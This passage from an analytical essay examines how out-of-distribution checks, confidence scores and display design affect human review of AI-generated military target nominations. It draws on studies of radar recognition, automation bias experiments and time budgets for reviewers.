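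The energy score uses the logits directly, because softmax discards part of the information in them. Subtracting 3 from each of the truck's logits gives 1.0, −1.5 and −2.4, and softmax turns these into the same scores as before, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. But smaller logits usually mean that the image contains less evidence for any label. The energy is minus the natural logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit, which is −ln(60.9) = −4.1 for the original logits and −ln(3.03) = −1.1 for the reduced ones. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar image, so a threshold of −2 would flag only the image with the reduced logits. This check still passes an unfamiliar object whose features count strongly towards a listed label, because that label's logit is large.

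A distance check ignores the labels and compares the image with the training images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, who work for the US Navy and Air Force and a contractor, used a common version:

1. They ran a reference set of images like those in training through the network and kept the output of its last hidden layer, a list of 256 numbers for each image. They scaled these lists to the same length and treated them as points in space.
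2. For each point they measured the distance to its nearest neighbour.
3. They sorted the distances and set the threshold so that 99 percent fell at or below it.
4. They ran each new image through the network and flagged it if its nearest neighbour in the reference set was farther away than the threshold.

The warning is designed to flag about 1 percent of images from the training conditions. It can miss unfamiliar objects because the network keeps mainly the features that help it tell its own labels apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a distance check did barely better than chance at detecting that the dogs were unfamiliar.

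The last approach flags an image when several models give it different scores. Dropout, which runs one model many times with random parts switched off, is a substitute that takes less computation. In both cases, disagreement suggests sparse training data. But the method gets worse as the training data grow. With enough pictures of trucks, lorries and buses, the models all give the same answers, even for a tractor they were never trained on, so the method does not flag it.

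### Counting hits and false alarms

The usual measure of a novelty check is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect check scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50 percent. A check that scores below 50 percent tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as the more familiar ones. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds at once, it doesn't show how many flags a reviewer will see.

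FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95 percent", is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a check when its threshold is set so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. The name is confusing because "positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that passes. A reviewer would probably take the term to mean a needless warning. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 models trained on a large set of photographs, the average FPR95 for checks based on scores or logits was over 60 percent.

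Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations show unfamiliar objects, and a novelty check flags 90 percent of those 50 and 20 percent of the other 950.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| All nominations | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 19 percent of flagged nominations show something unfamiliar, because familiar objects are much more common. The check is still useful because only 0.7 percent of unflagged nominations show something unfamiliar, compared with 5 percent of all nominations.

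A stricter threshold would produce fewer flags. If 95 percent of the familiar nominations passed, there would be about 48 false alarms instead of 190. But if 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones passed too, the check would miss 30 of them and catch 20. The vendor can't settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how much time the reviewers have and how much harm a missed object could cause.

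### Near misses

A civilian version of a military vehicle is the hardest input to flag. Armies buy many trucks that the manufacturers also sell to haulage firms, with the same cab and chassis. If the training data contain only the army version, the civilian one will share nearly all its features. The civilian truck will then get a high score and low energy, its point will lie close to those of army trucks, and several models will agree on the label. All four checks fail together because they depend on the same kind of features.

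Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested such warnings on photographs of aircraft. They trained classifiers on 50 variants and tested them on 50 others. Among the unseen aircraft that scored at least 0.9, a check based on the top score accepted 48 percent as known. Replacing the network with a much stronger one, DINOv2, raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10 to 50 percent, but it also raised the share of high-scoring unseen aircraft that the system accepted from 48 to 87 percent. When the check used the energy score instead, that share rose from 93 to 98 percent. A better model would therefore not solve the problem, and could make it worse.

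An average over all unfamiliar objects can hide these cases. On photographs of birds, the top-score check accepted 16 percent of all unseen birds but 44 percent of those that scored at least 0.9.

Chen and colleagues propose a stricter test of the winning label. It checks whether the image lies close enough to that label's own training images, whether another label is nearly as close, whether most of the neighbouring images carry the same label, and whether that label's average image is clearly the nearest. Only the weakest of these four results counts. The test also measures how far the image departs from the general pattern of the training data. It cut the accepted share of high-scoring unseen aircraft to 7 percent, but at that setting it also rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft. For birds, it accepted 20 percent of the high-scoring unseen images and rejected 41 percent of the known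 ones. A reviewer could use such a test only if staff had another way to examine the many real trucks it rejected.

In the example of 1,000 nominations, suppose the 50 unfamiliar objects are all civilian versions of army trucks, and the check catches only 15 of them while still raising 190 false alarms. Of the 795 nominations without a flag, 35 show a civilian version, or 4.4 percent, which is only slightly below the 5 percent without any check.

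### Results on radar and satellite images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud, has been the main testing ground for military target recognition. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained classifiers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on seven of ten vehicle types and used the other three as unknowns. With 25 training images per type, the AUROC (the probability that a known vehicle gets a higher score than an unknown input) was 84 percent for the three unseen types and over 99 percent for random noise. The network was also trained to give equal scores to all labels on unrelated radar images, mostly of ships. Without those images, the AUROC for noise was 21 percent, so noise usually got higher scores than real vehicles.

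The same study found that known vehicles seen from a much steeper angle scored about as low as unknown vehicles. Any threshold strict enough to flag most unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at the new angle.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection* (2024) ran each simulated radar image through a model 100 times with dropout. Comparing the whole spread of the 100 outputs with the spread on validation images improved results on wakes at angles missing from the training data, and it identified most of those images. Averaging the outputs did not improve results. The dataset had only 224 images.

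Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, here from satellites and radar). They left one ship type at a time out of the training data and measured how well each check detected it. The table gives the best model's AUROC, in percent, for each case.

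| Unseen ship type | Images | Low top score | Disagreement between dropout runs | Distance from the nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Sharp | 63 | 52 | 60 |
| Fishing | Sharp | 42 | 49 | 66 |
| Tanker | Sharp | 43 | 50 | 88 |
| Cargo | Coarse | 46 | 50 | 58 |
| Fishing | Coarse | 75 | 52 | 83 |
| Tanker | Coarse | 58 | 52 | 48 |

Distance worked best overall, but for tankers its score fell from 88 percent in the sharp images to slightly worse than chance in the coarse ones. Even these figures are optimistic, because a force can't know in advance which of six models will be best at detecting a type of ship it hasn't thought of. Disagreement may have given near-random results partly because only the small classifier on top of each network varied between runs.

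A model that identified known ships accurately could still be poor at flagging unknown ones. When cargo ships were the unseen type in the sharp images, one model labelled 97 percent of the known ships correctly, but no check for unseen ships exceeded an AUROC of 63 percent. Distance was also often nearly useless for finding ordinary mistakes among known types. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a single score for detecting both unknown types and mistakes among known ones. That may help a machine decide what to reject, but a reviewer would want to know which problem caused the warning.

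Rainey and colleagues tested whether a flag predicts a wrong label. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and examined four of the networks closely. The distance check flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise. On real radar images from familiar angles, it flagged between 16 and 32 percent, depending on the network. The networks labelled 52 to 78 percent of the flagged images correctly, against 76 to 92 percent of the others, so a flag was a reason to doubt the label more. This relationship did not hold at a steeper angle, where the check flagged 82 to 96 percent of images. The network with the most flags was also the most accurate there, labelling 81 percent of images correctly, while another labelled only 26 percent correctly. That test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, but the researchers also found little correlation between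 flags and accuracy in most comparisons across 50 networks.

Some laboratory results are better. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) recognises targets from range profiles, which record the strength of the radar echo along the line of sight. Under simulated jamming, it accepted 99.75 percent of known targets and had an AUROC of 90.5 percent for detecting unknown ones. These two figures aren't enough to work out how many unknown targets it also accepted at that setting.

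Some newer methods use networks trained on pictures paired with text, which can compare an image with written descriptions. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, found that these methods struggled on three harder tests and that none was consistently best. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, argue that existing methods are poorly suited to satellite and aerial images and report better results from one built for them. Researchers are still looking for a good method for radar target recognition. The contest described in *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (2024) scored entrants on out-of-distribution detection as well as accuracy, and Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues (2025), in *4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*, again asked teams to improve both.

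### What a flag should do

The mildest response is to colour the label, for instance by showing "military truck, 0.90" in orange. This adds no delay and blocks nothing. In the example, though, 190 of the 235 orange labels would be on familiar vehicles, so reviewers could reasonably start to ignore the colour.

The software could also withhold its label when an image fails the check, as Inkawhich's 2023 system does. The reviewer then has to look at the vehicle without a suggestion. But flagged labels can be right more often than not, as they were on the real radar images from familiar angles, so hiding them can deprive the reviewer of useful information. As a compromise, the software could show "possible military truck" without the 0.90, because engineers calibrated that number on familiar images and it has no established meaning for this one.

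Requiring a second sensor gives the reviewer new evidence. If each of the 235 flags took ten minutes of drone time, the total would be about 39 hours, four-fifths of it spent on familiar vehicles. The second sensor must also be able to show the relevant difference. A thermal camera probably can't distinguish the army and civilian versions of the same truck, but a person who can read the number plate might.

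Stopping the nomination protects people best when the flag is right, but a false flag may make the force lose a real target. In the example, stopping every flagged nomination would block a fifth of the familiar ones. A hard stop makes more sense for gross mismatches, such as a feed from the wrong kind of sensor. In the radar test, the distance check flagged all the photographs and noise, and it would probably still catch them with a threshold loose enough to pass most real radar images.

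Whichever response a force chooses, the flag should show what triggered it. A distance check has already found the nearest training images, so it can display them with little extra computation. If the nearest images of military trucks were all taken in a desert and the nominated truck is in snow, the reviewer has a specific reason for doubt. If those images show the same cab with a different cargo bed, the reviewer should look at the bed.

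### When there is no flag

A reviewer may take the lack of a flag as confirmation that the label is right. Chen and colleagues point out that some screening systems send low-confidence cases to a person and pass the rest automatically, so confident mistakes go unreviewed. A targeting staff could do much the same by examining flagged nominations closely and approving the others at a glance. It is unknown how often reviewers would do this, because these studies tested only software.

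The danger is greatest when a familiar object has a new role. Suppose 95 of the 950 familiar vehicles in the example are army trucks that now belong to farmers. They look exactly like the trucks in the training data, so the check flags them at the same 20 percent rate as other familiar vehicles, flagging 19 and passing 76. The 765 nominations without a flag then include these 76 trucks and the 5 unfamiliar objects that the check missed, so 81 of them, or more than 10 percent, are wrong or doubtful even though the check works as designed.

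The display could reduce the risk by showing what the check covers, for example "image resembles training data; current use not assessed". It should also show when the check did not run, since a blank space would look the same as a pass.

### A declared list of tested conditions

A much simpler safeguard is a declared operating envelope, a list of the sensors, viewing angles, places, seasons and object types that engineers have tested. Software compares the data recorded with each image against the list and warns the reviewer if anything falls outside it. This check needs no machine learning, and it would have detected both changes when the missile-recognition program failed on data from a new sensor at a new angle.

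The entries need to come from tests, because some changes affect accuracy far more than others. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, measured how well radar models recognised 40 types of vehicle when one condition changed between training and testing. The table gives the average accuracy across vehicle types for the best overall combination of model and training method. That model was pretrained partly on unlabelled images from the same collection.

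| What changed | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same conditions | Same conditions | 99% |
| Radar frequency | X band | Ku band | 98% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | One setting | Three others | 96% |
| Direction of view | 0 to 60 degrees | 60 to 360 degrees | 66% |
| Steepness of view | 15 degrees | 30, 45 and 60 degrees | 64% |
| Background | Simple | Cluttered | 48% |

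On these figures, this model's envelope could be broad for frequency and polarisation but would need narrow limits for angle and background. It would not apply to another model. Rainey and colleagues' networks differed only in their random starting points, yet their accuracy at the steeper angle ranged from 26 to 81 percent. An armed force would therefore have to repeat the tests after each retraining.

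Each entry should also show the result for each type of target, not just a single accuracy figure. Awais and colleagues trained a model on coarse radar images of ships from one satellite and tested it on sharp images from another. Its overall accuracy was 64 percent, but it labelled nearly every ship "cargo" and recognised no tankers and almost no fishing boats.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists what recognition systems must cope with, including new target types, unseen imaging conditions, different sensors, changes in a target's pose, and jamming. An envelope could have a heading for most of these, but two sensors, four seasons, five regions and three ranges of viewing angle already make 120 combinations, and nobody will test them all. If the force lists only the combinations it has tested, much of its work will fall outside the envelope. It could also include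 summer in the mountains because the system did well in summer and in the mountains separately, but it would then be guessing that the system can handle the two together.

The envelope also can't detect an unlisted object, because someone would have to identify the object before checking it against the list. It also misses a sudden dust storm in a listed region, which a learned check might detect. But if the list of object types shows that the training data contained the army version of a truck and no civilian version, the reviewer knows to rule out a civilian truck even when the image triggers no warning.

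The reviewer's screen could therefore show the results of both methods in one line: "Military truck. Camera angle 50 degrees, tested only to 30. Image resembles training data. No civilian version of this truck in training data." The reviewer could then ask for a view from a lower angle and look for features that only the army version has.

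## What people do with scores, labels and explanations

A reviewer who sees a score, a label and an explanation might still approve a target out of habit or reject it out of dislike for machines. Measuring how often either happens requires experiments with people, and few have included military participants. Some of these experiments count how often people approve a strike, others count how often people are right, and most leave out numerical scores such as 0.90.

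### Human advice against machine advice

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. According to its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), describes the study as an experimental survey. Participants assessed intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence came from either AI or human analysts.

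Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes on the advice of human intelligence officers than on the advice of AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

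These results concern whether people approve strikes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a right answer for the scenarios, and a lower approval rate is not an error in itself. Suppose one group approves 70 of 100 strikes on human advice and another approves 60 of the same 100 on machine advice. The second group did better if the ten extra strikes it refused would have hit delivery lorries, and worse if they would have hit trucks full of shells.

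The finding about automation bias has the same limit. It shows that people didn't favour the machine over a human analyst, but a test for automation bias also has to include the machine's accuracy. If only 50 of those 100 strikes were justified, the group that approved 60 on machine advice approved too many, even though the other group approved more. Preferring the human can also be sensible, because a commander can telephone an analyst and ask where the depot report came from.

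A reader who summarised the paper in the comments under Schneier's post says that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to the strike scenarios. If both groups received this data, the gap could have closed because people accepted more of the machine's advice or because they became more critical of the human's. According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which is consistent with either explanation. The same reader lists traits that went with higher approval, including vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics. None of these traits is evidence about a target, so two reviewers looking at the same screen could reach different decisions for reasons that no display would show.

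### Correct and incorrect labels

The decisions in the Australian experiment did have right answers. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim a simulated remote gun that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and some had none.

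The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly.

What the stranger held made a large difference in the cabin series. Dobos and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a correct decision, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the sharper clips the baseline was 0.84, and the estimate for the object was −1.72, with the rifle coded as −1 and the camera as 1. Read as an ordinary logit model, this gives

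rifle: 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, or about 93 percent correct

camera: 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or about 29 percent correct.

The correct decision was to shoot the man with the rifle and spare the man with the camera. The estimates therefore imply that cadets usually shot the man with the camera, so a correct label could improve many of their decisions.

The estimated effect of a correct label in those clips was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.41 to 0.41, so a correct label could have moved the 29 percent to anywhere between 22 and 38 percent. The experiment rules out an effect large enough for most of the men with cameras to be identified correctly, but a useful improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed. In the sharper clips of the other series, the baseline was 2.98, or about 95 percent correct, so labels could hardly have improved on it.

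Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because the instructions warned that labels could be wrong and because the cadets could see the scene for themselves. An analyst who replays the drone video can also see the scene. A commander at the end of the approval chain who sees only "military truck" on a list cannot, so the result doesn't apply there. The labels also had no scores, so the experiment didn't test whether "camera, 0.95" would have had more influence than "camera".

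### Advice that contradicts a first answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tests whether advice changes people's minds. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and in the harder rounds one of these features was hidden. After their first answer, cadets received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested on such images or as still being tested. In a control condition, cadets received no advice.

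The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, a little knowledge of AI was associated with more automation bias, and the bias levelled off as knowledge grew.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
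| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |

The cadets responded to the description of the testing, and the public didn't. Neither group treated the machine very differently from the human, but the Israeli participants did. The stakes may explain this difference, because identifying an aircraft by its tail involves no decision about civilian deaths.

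The bottom row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because much of the advice it covers was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong AI advice in the easier rounds and adjusted for background and skill, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent.

The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. These figures probably don't measure aversion, because they seem to count every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice disagreed with the first answer. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in total. About 45 percent of those rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 1,580, which is close to the 1,592 rounds on which the reported percentages are based. On that count, a cadet who correctly named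 the aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would be classed as averse. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

Rejecting correct output can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after discarding, by one account, a correct identification from the ship's Aegis combat system.

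The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and the lower rate of wrong switches supports this. But the software chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so advice described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the rest. The cadets acted sensibly on the information they had, but it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. A reviewer would be similarly misled by trusting a 0.90 from a vendor's summer test when the detector is working in snow.

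The two groups are also not closely comparable. The public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got only 52 percent right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, against 77 percent for the cadets. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Participants in both groups could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment couldn't detect failures to act when the software gives no advice, such as overlooking a person it hasn't marked with a box.

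Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate detector can still let fewer errors through, even if reviewers become less careful. If wrong nominations fall from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, and reviewers who used to stop 80 percent of them now stop only half, the number that gets through falls from 20 to 5. But an armed force can't assume its reviewers will stay as alert as they were when the software was less accurate.

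### Displays that show how sure the software is

A few studies did show a figure for each object. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of displaying the probability attached to a target's identity on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map application for troops. One design printed the probability in a label beside the target. The other showed a dot, and the number appeared when the user moved the pointer over it. The researchers simulated a battle with the US Army's OneSAF software, paused it at decision points and measured how well users understood the situation.

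Users understood the situation best with the label, where they read all the relevant probabilities because they didn't have to open anything. The sample was small, and the study compared only these two designs. Still, the result suggests that in the truck example, if 0.90 appears only when somebody clicks on the yellow box, some reviewers will approve the nomination without seeing that number. But users can understand the situation and still decide badly, for example by reading "0.60" correctly and approving too many such targets.

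*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, examined how people decide whether a soldier is a friend or an enemy. Participants in virtual reality saw a soldier advancing towards them and had to judge from the camouflage pattern. The display added a simulated machine assessment with its uncertainty. Some versions used hypothetical outcome plots, which animate a probability as a series of possible outcomes. A 90 percent chance of "enemy", for example, could appear as nine flashes of "enemy" for every flash of "friendly".

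When the pattern was easy to see, participants were slow to call anyone an enemy. They were less cautious about distant soldiers, which Gardony and colleagues interpret as more trust in the machine. This fits the Australian result, in which cadets with a clear view ignored the labels. Greater trust at a distance is worrying, because a distant target covers few pixels and the software is also likely to perform worst there. Gardony and colleagues' 2024 conference paper cites earlier research in which imperfect aids increased false alarms and narrowed users' attention.

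McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the effect of showing reliability case by case, using an aid that helped pilots recognise ice on the aircraft. Their study concerns aviation, not combat. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, so they couldn't tell which particular warning to doubt. The other half saw the aid's confidence change as conditions changed. They stalled less often because of ice and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

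In a combat identification study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), participants engaged targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that showed each target's identity and the aid's own reliability. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the two than when identity and reliability appeared separately. A random mesh, a patterned patch that showed reliability graphically, worked better than a pie chart.

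| Study | What the researchers varied | Confidence or reliability shown for each case | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Human or machine advice, amount of detail | None reported | None reported |
| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect or no labels | No | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Adviser, description of its testing, correctness | No, only the description | Yes |
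| *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* | Visible label or hover | Yes | Scored understanding, not strikes |
| Gardony and colleagues | Form of the uncertainty display | Yes | Yes |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Overall or updated confidence | Yes | Scored stalls and recoveries |
| Neyedli and colleagues | Form and position of the display | Yes | Yes |

None of these experiments gave trained targeting staff a calibrated score for each nomination and then compared their decisions with the truth.

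### When the score changes the reviewer's own confidence

Civilian research suggests that a score can affect people's confidence in their own judgment as well as their decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment by Jingshu Li and others, people made decisions with an AI that stated its confidence. Their own confidence moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted after they stopped working with the AI. It was weaker when people learned straight away whether each decision was correct.

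A procedure that treats the reviewer as a second source can count the same evidence twice if the reviewer has seen the detector's score. Suppose the score is calibrated for a setting where half the vehicles are military, so 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. The reviewer glances at the same frame, sees a blurred vehicle, reads "0.90" and reports being 90 percent sure. If a commander treats these as two independent opinions, the odds become 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of nearly 0.99. But the reviewer's certainty came from the score, so the evidence still supports only 9 to 1.

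The experiment tested immediate feedback as the remedy, but targeting staff can rarely get it. They could get it in training, on recorded video where the engineers know what every vehicle was, though no one has tested whether the habit would last into operations. The participants were also not officers with years of experience in their task, and experts may hold more firmly to their own judgment.

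### People and prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared prediction sets, whose length varies from case to case, with lists of a fixed length. Both kinds contained the true answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the sets that varied in length, probably because a long list showed them that the case was hard.

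Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked people online to label pictures with the help of a model. For easy pictures, conformal prediction sets helped no more than showing the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes helped less. The sets had some advantage on pictures unlike the training data, especially when they were small, but they lose their statistical guarantee on such pictures.

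It is harder to decide how much freedom people should have to choose a label outside the system's list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 participants in which some could choose only from the list and others could go outside it. Those restricted to the list were more accurate. People who went outside it were apparently wrong more often than the list was.

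That rule suits a task where every picture shows something on the list, but in targeting the object may not be on it. The periscope officer in the HENSOLDT scenario, who recognised a whaler from its harpoon, could not have given the right answer from a list of fighting ships. A reviewer of the truck could not answer "ambulance" if the list left it out. In all these experiments, people were also naming objects, and nobody has shown that naming objects more accurately leads to better decisions about whether to attack.

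### Whether the reviewer needs an explanation

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much of the machine's reasoning a reviewer has to see. The legal argument starts from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Verifying a claim means testing it against something that could prove it false. If the software gives a label without a basis, the reviewer doesn't know what to test, and approval only repeats the label. On this view, an opaque output can't support a lawful decision unless somebody checks the target another way.

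Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the legal risks of AI decision-support software, including how it affects precautions in attack. Kahn and colleagues count them among the scholars who warn that such software may turn active decision-makers into passive recipients of its output. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the duty to verify targets into legal qualification (roughly, which kinds of people and things are lawful targets), classification (whether this one belongs to such a kind), and identification or location.

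In Wolf's division, a heat map of the pixels that led the detector to label a vehicle "military truck" is relevant to classification, but it doesn't show whether the truck still belongs to the army.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher, argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that the demand for explanations is overrated. Explanations mainly help the people who design a system and find its faults. People who use the system in the field need to know how it behaves, which they learn by training with it as part of a team. Wood adds that explanations may do harm, because users may assume that an explainable system seldom makes mistakes. He thinks people expect too much from explainable AI, but he doesn't oppose it.

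The Israeli result, that people accepted the machine's advice more readily once they had more detail, is consistent with both the lawyers' view and Wood's worry. The details may have helped people verify the advice, or a few source details may have reassured them whether or not those details supported the strike. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting a flaw in some of the details, such as a depot report that is two years old. If approvals fell only in the flawed cases, the details would be helping people to verify. *Black Box Warfare* doesn't appear to have tested this.

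According to the reader's summary, the explanation that participants saw was provenance, meaning data about the target and where the data came from. The lawyers' argument requires only this kind of explanation. An account of how the model turned those data into a recommendation is a different kind, which Wood regards as useful mainly to engineers. A reviewer can check a radar track or the date of a photograph, but can do very little with the weights of a neural network.

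The West Point results give Wood some support. The cadets got no explanation of the advice, only a sentence about how well tested the adviser was, and they used that sentence when the public didn't. Kahn and colleagues also cite Romeo and Conti, who concluded in a 2025 review that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify the output themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

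The same experiment shows the weak point in Wood's position. Trust based on a testing record is only as sound as the record, and the record in that experiment was made up. The missile-recognition program that the Air Force general described would have looked predictable to a team that had trained with it on the original sensor. A team would have to relearn how the software behaves after each change of sensor and each new version of the model.

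The Australian cadets complicate both positions, because having the evidence didn't ensure that they used it well. They had the raw video, which is better evidence than any explanation, but by the model's estimates they still shot most of the men with cameras.

I think the dispute turns on what else the reviewer can look at.

A reviewer can check the truck's label by replaying the video or sending a second sensor, and can reject a wrong label without knowing why the detector produced it. Wood's position is reasonable in that case, provided somebody keeps checking the scores against results. It is much weaker for software that names a person as a fighter from phone records and contacts. No picture of the person would confirm or refute that label, so a reviewer who can't see the records can't test it. It would also be hard for a team to learn how far to trust such software, because they would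 seldom find out which of the people named were fighters.

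## Review time, target volume and the order of information

Replaying the drone video or sending a second sensor takes time. A reviewer who sees "military truck, 0.90", the date of the image and a list of warnings can look into all of them if there are two hours for each nomination, but in twenty seconds can only read the label and press a button.

### A time budget for 1,000 nominations

Suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours each and receive 1,000 nominations. The time for each one is

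(20 × 12 × 60) / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes,

or 7.2 minutes if two people check every nomination independently. The staffing is illustrative, and it leaves no time for meals, briefings or handovers.

Armed forces rarely publish how long a single check takes, so the times in this table are assumptions as well.

| Check on the truck | What the reviewer does | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Finds the date of the image and whether the old depot report came from the same software | 5 minutes |
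| Fresh image | Directs a drone that is already nearby and watches the truck | 10 minutes |
| Civilian use | Looks for sales records and ambulance routes, and asks someone who knows the road | 30 minutes |

Together they take 45 minutes of work, and the wait can be much longer if no drone is near. The closest published figure is for commercial data. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that staff had met Central Command's requests for such data in under 24 hours. He presented this as fast, but a truck could be far from its original position by then.

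| Nominations in 12 hours | Minutes each, one reviewer | Minutes each, two reviewers | What one reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 72 | All three checks, with time to spare |
| 320 | 45 | 22.5 | All three checks |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 | Provenance or a fresh image, but not quite both |
| 3,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 | None of the three |

The screen is the same in every row. To make all three checks on 1,000 nominations, the force would need 63 reviewers, or 125 if two people checked each one.

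Nominations also arrive in bursts. If 300 come in the first hour, 20 reviewers who spend 14.4 minutes on each will finish 83 and leave 217 waiting. Clearing those would take another 2.6 hours, even if nothing else arrived. To finish all 300 within the hour, the reviewers would have to spend only four minutes on each, and a commander watching the queue grow will probably tell them to work that fast.

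### How fast real reviews go

The 2026 Iran campaign had more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. According to Just Security, that is ten times what staffs could process before Maven. The pace then slowed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

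These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a review. Nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were or how many nominations they rejected, and planners had probably examined many of the first day's targets in the weeks before the war. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that Congress didn't know much more. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the outlet he was confident that there was a human in the loop, which could be true at any of the speeds in the table.

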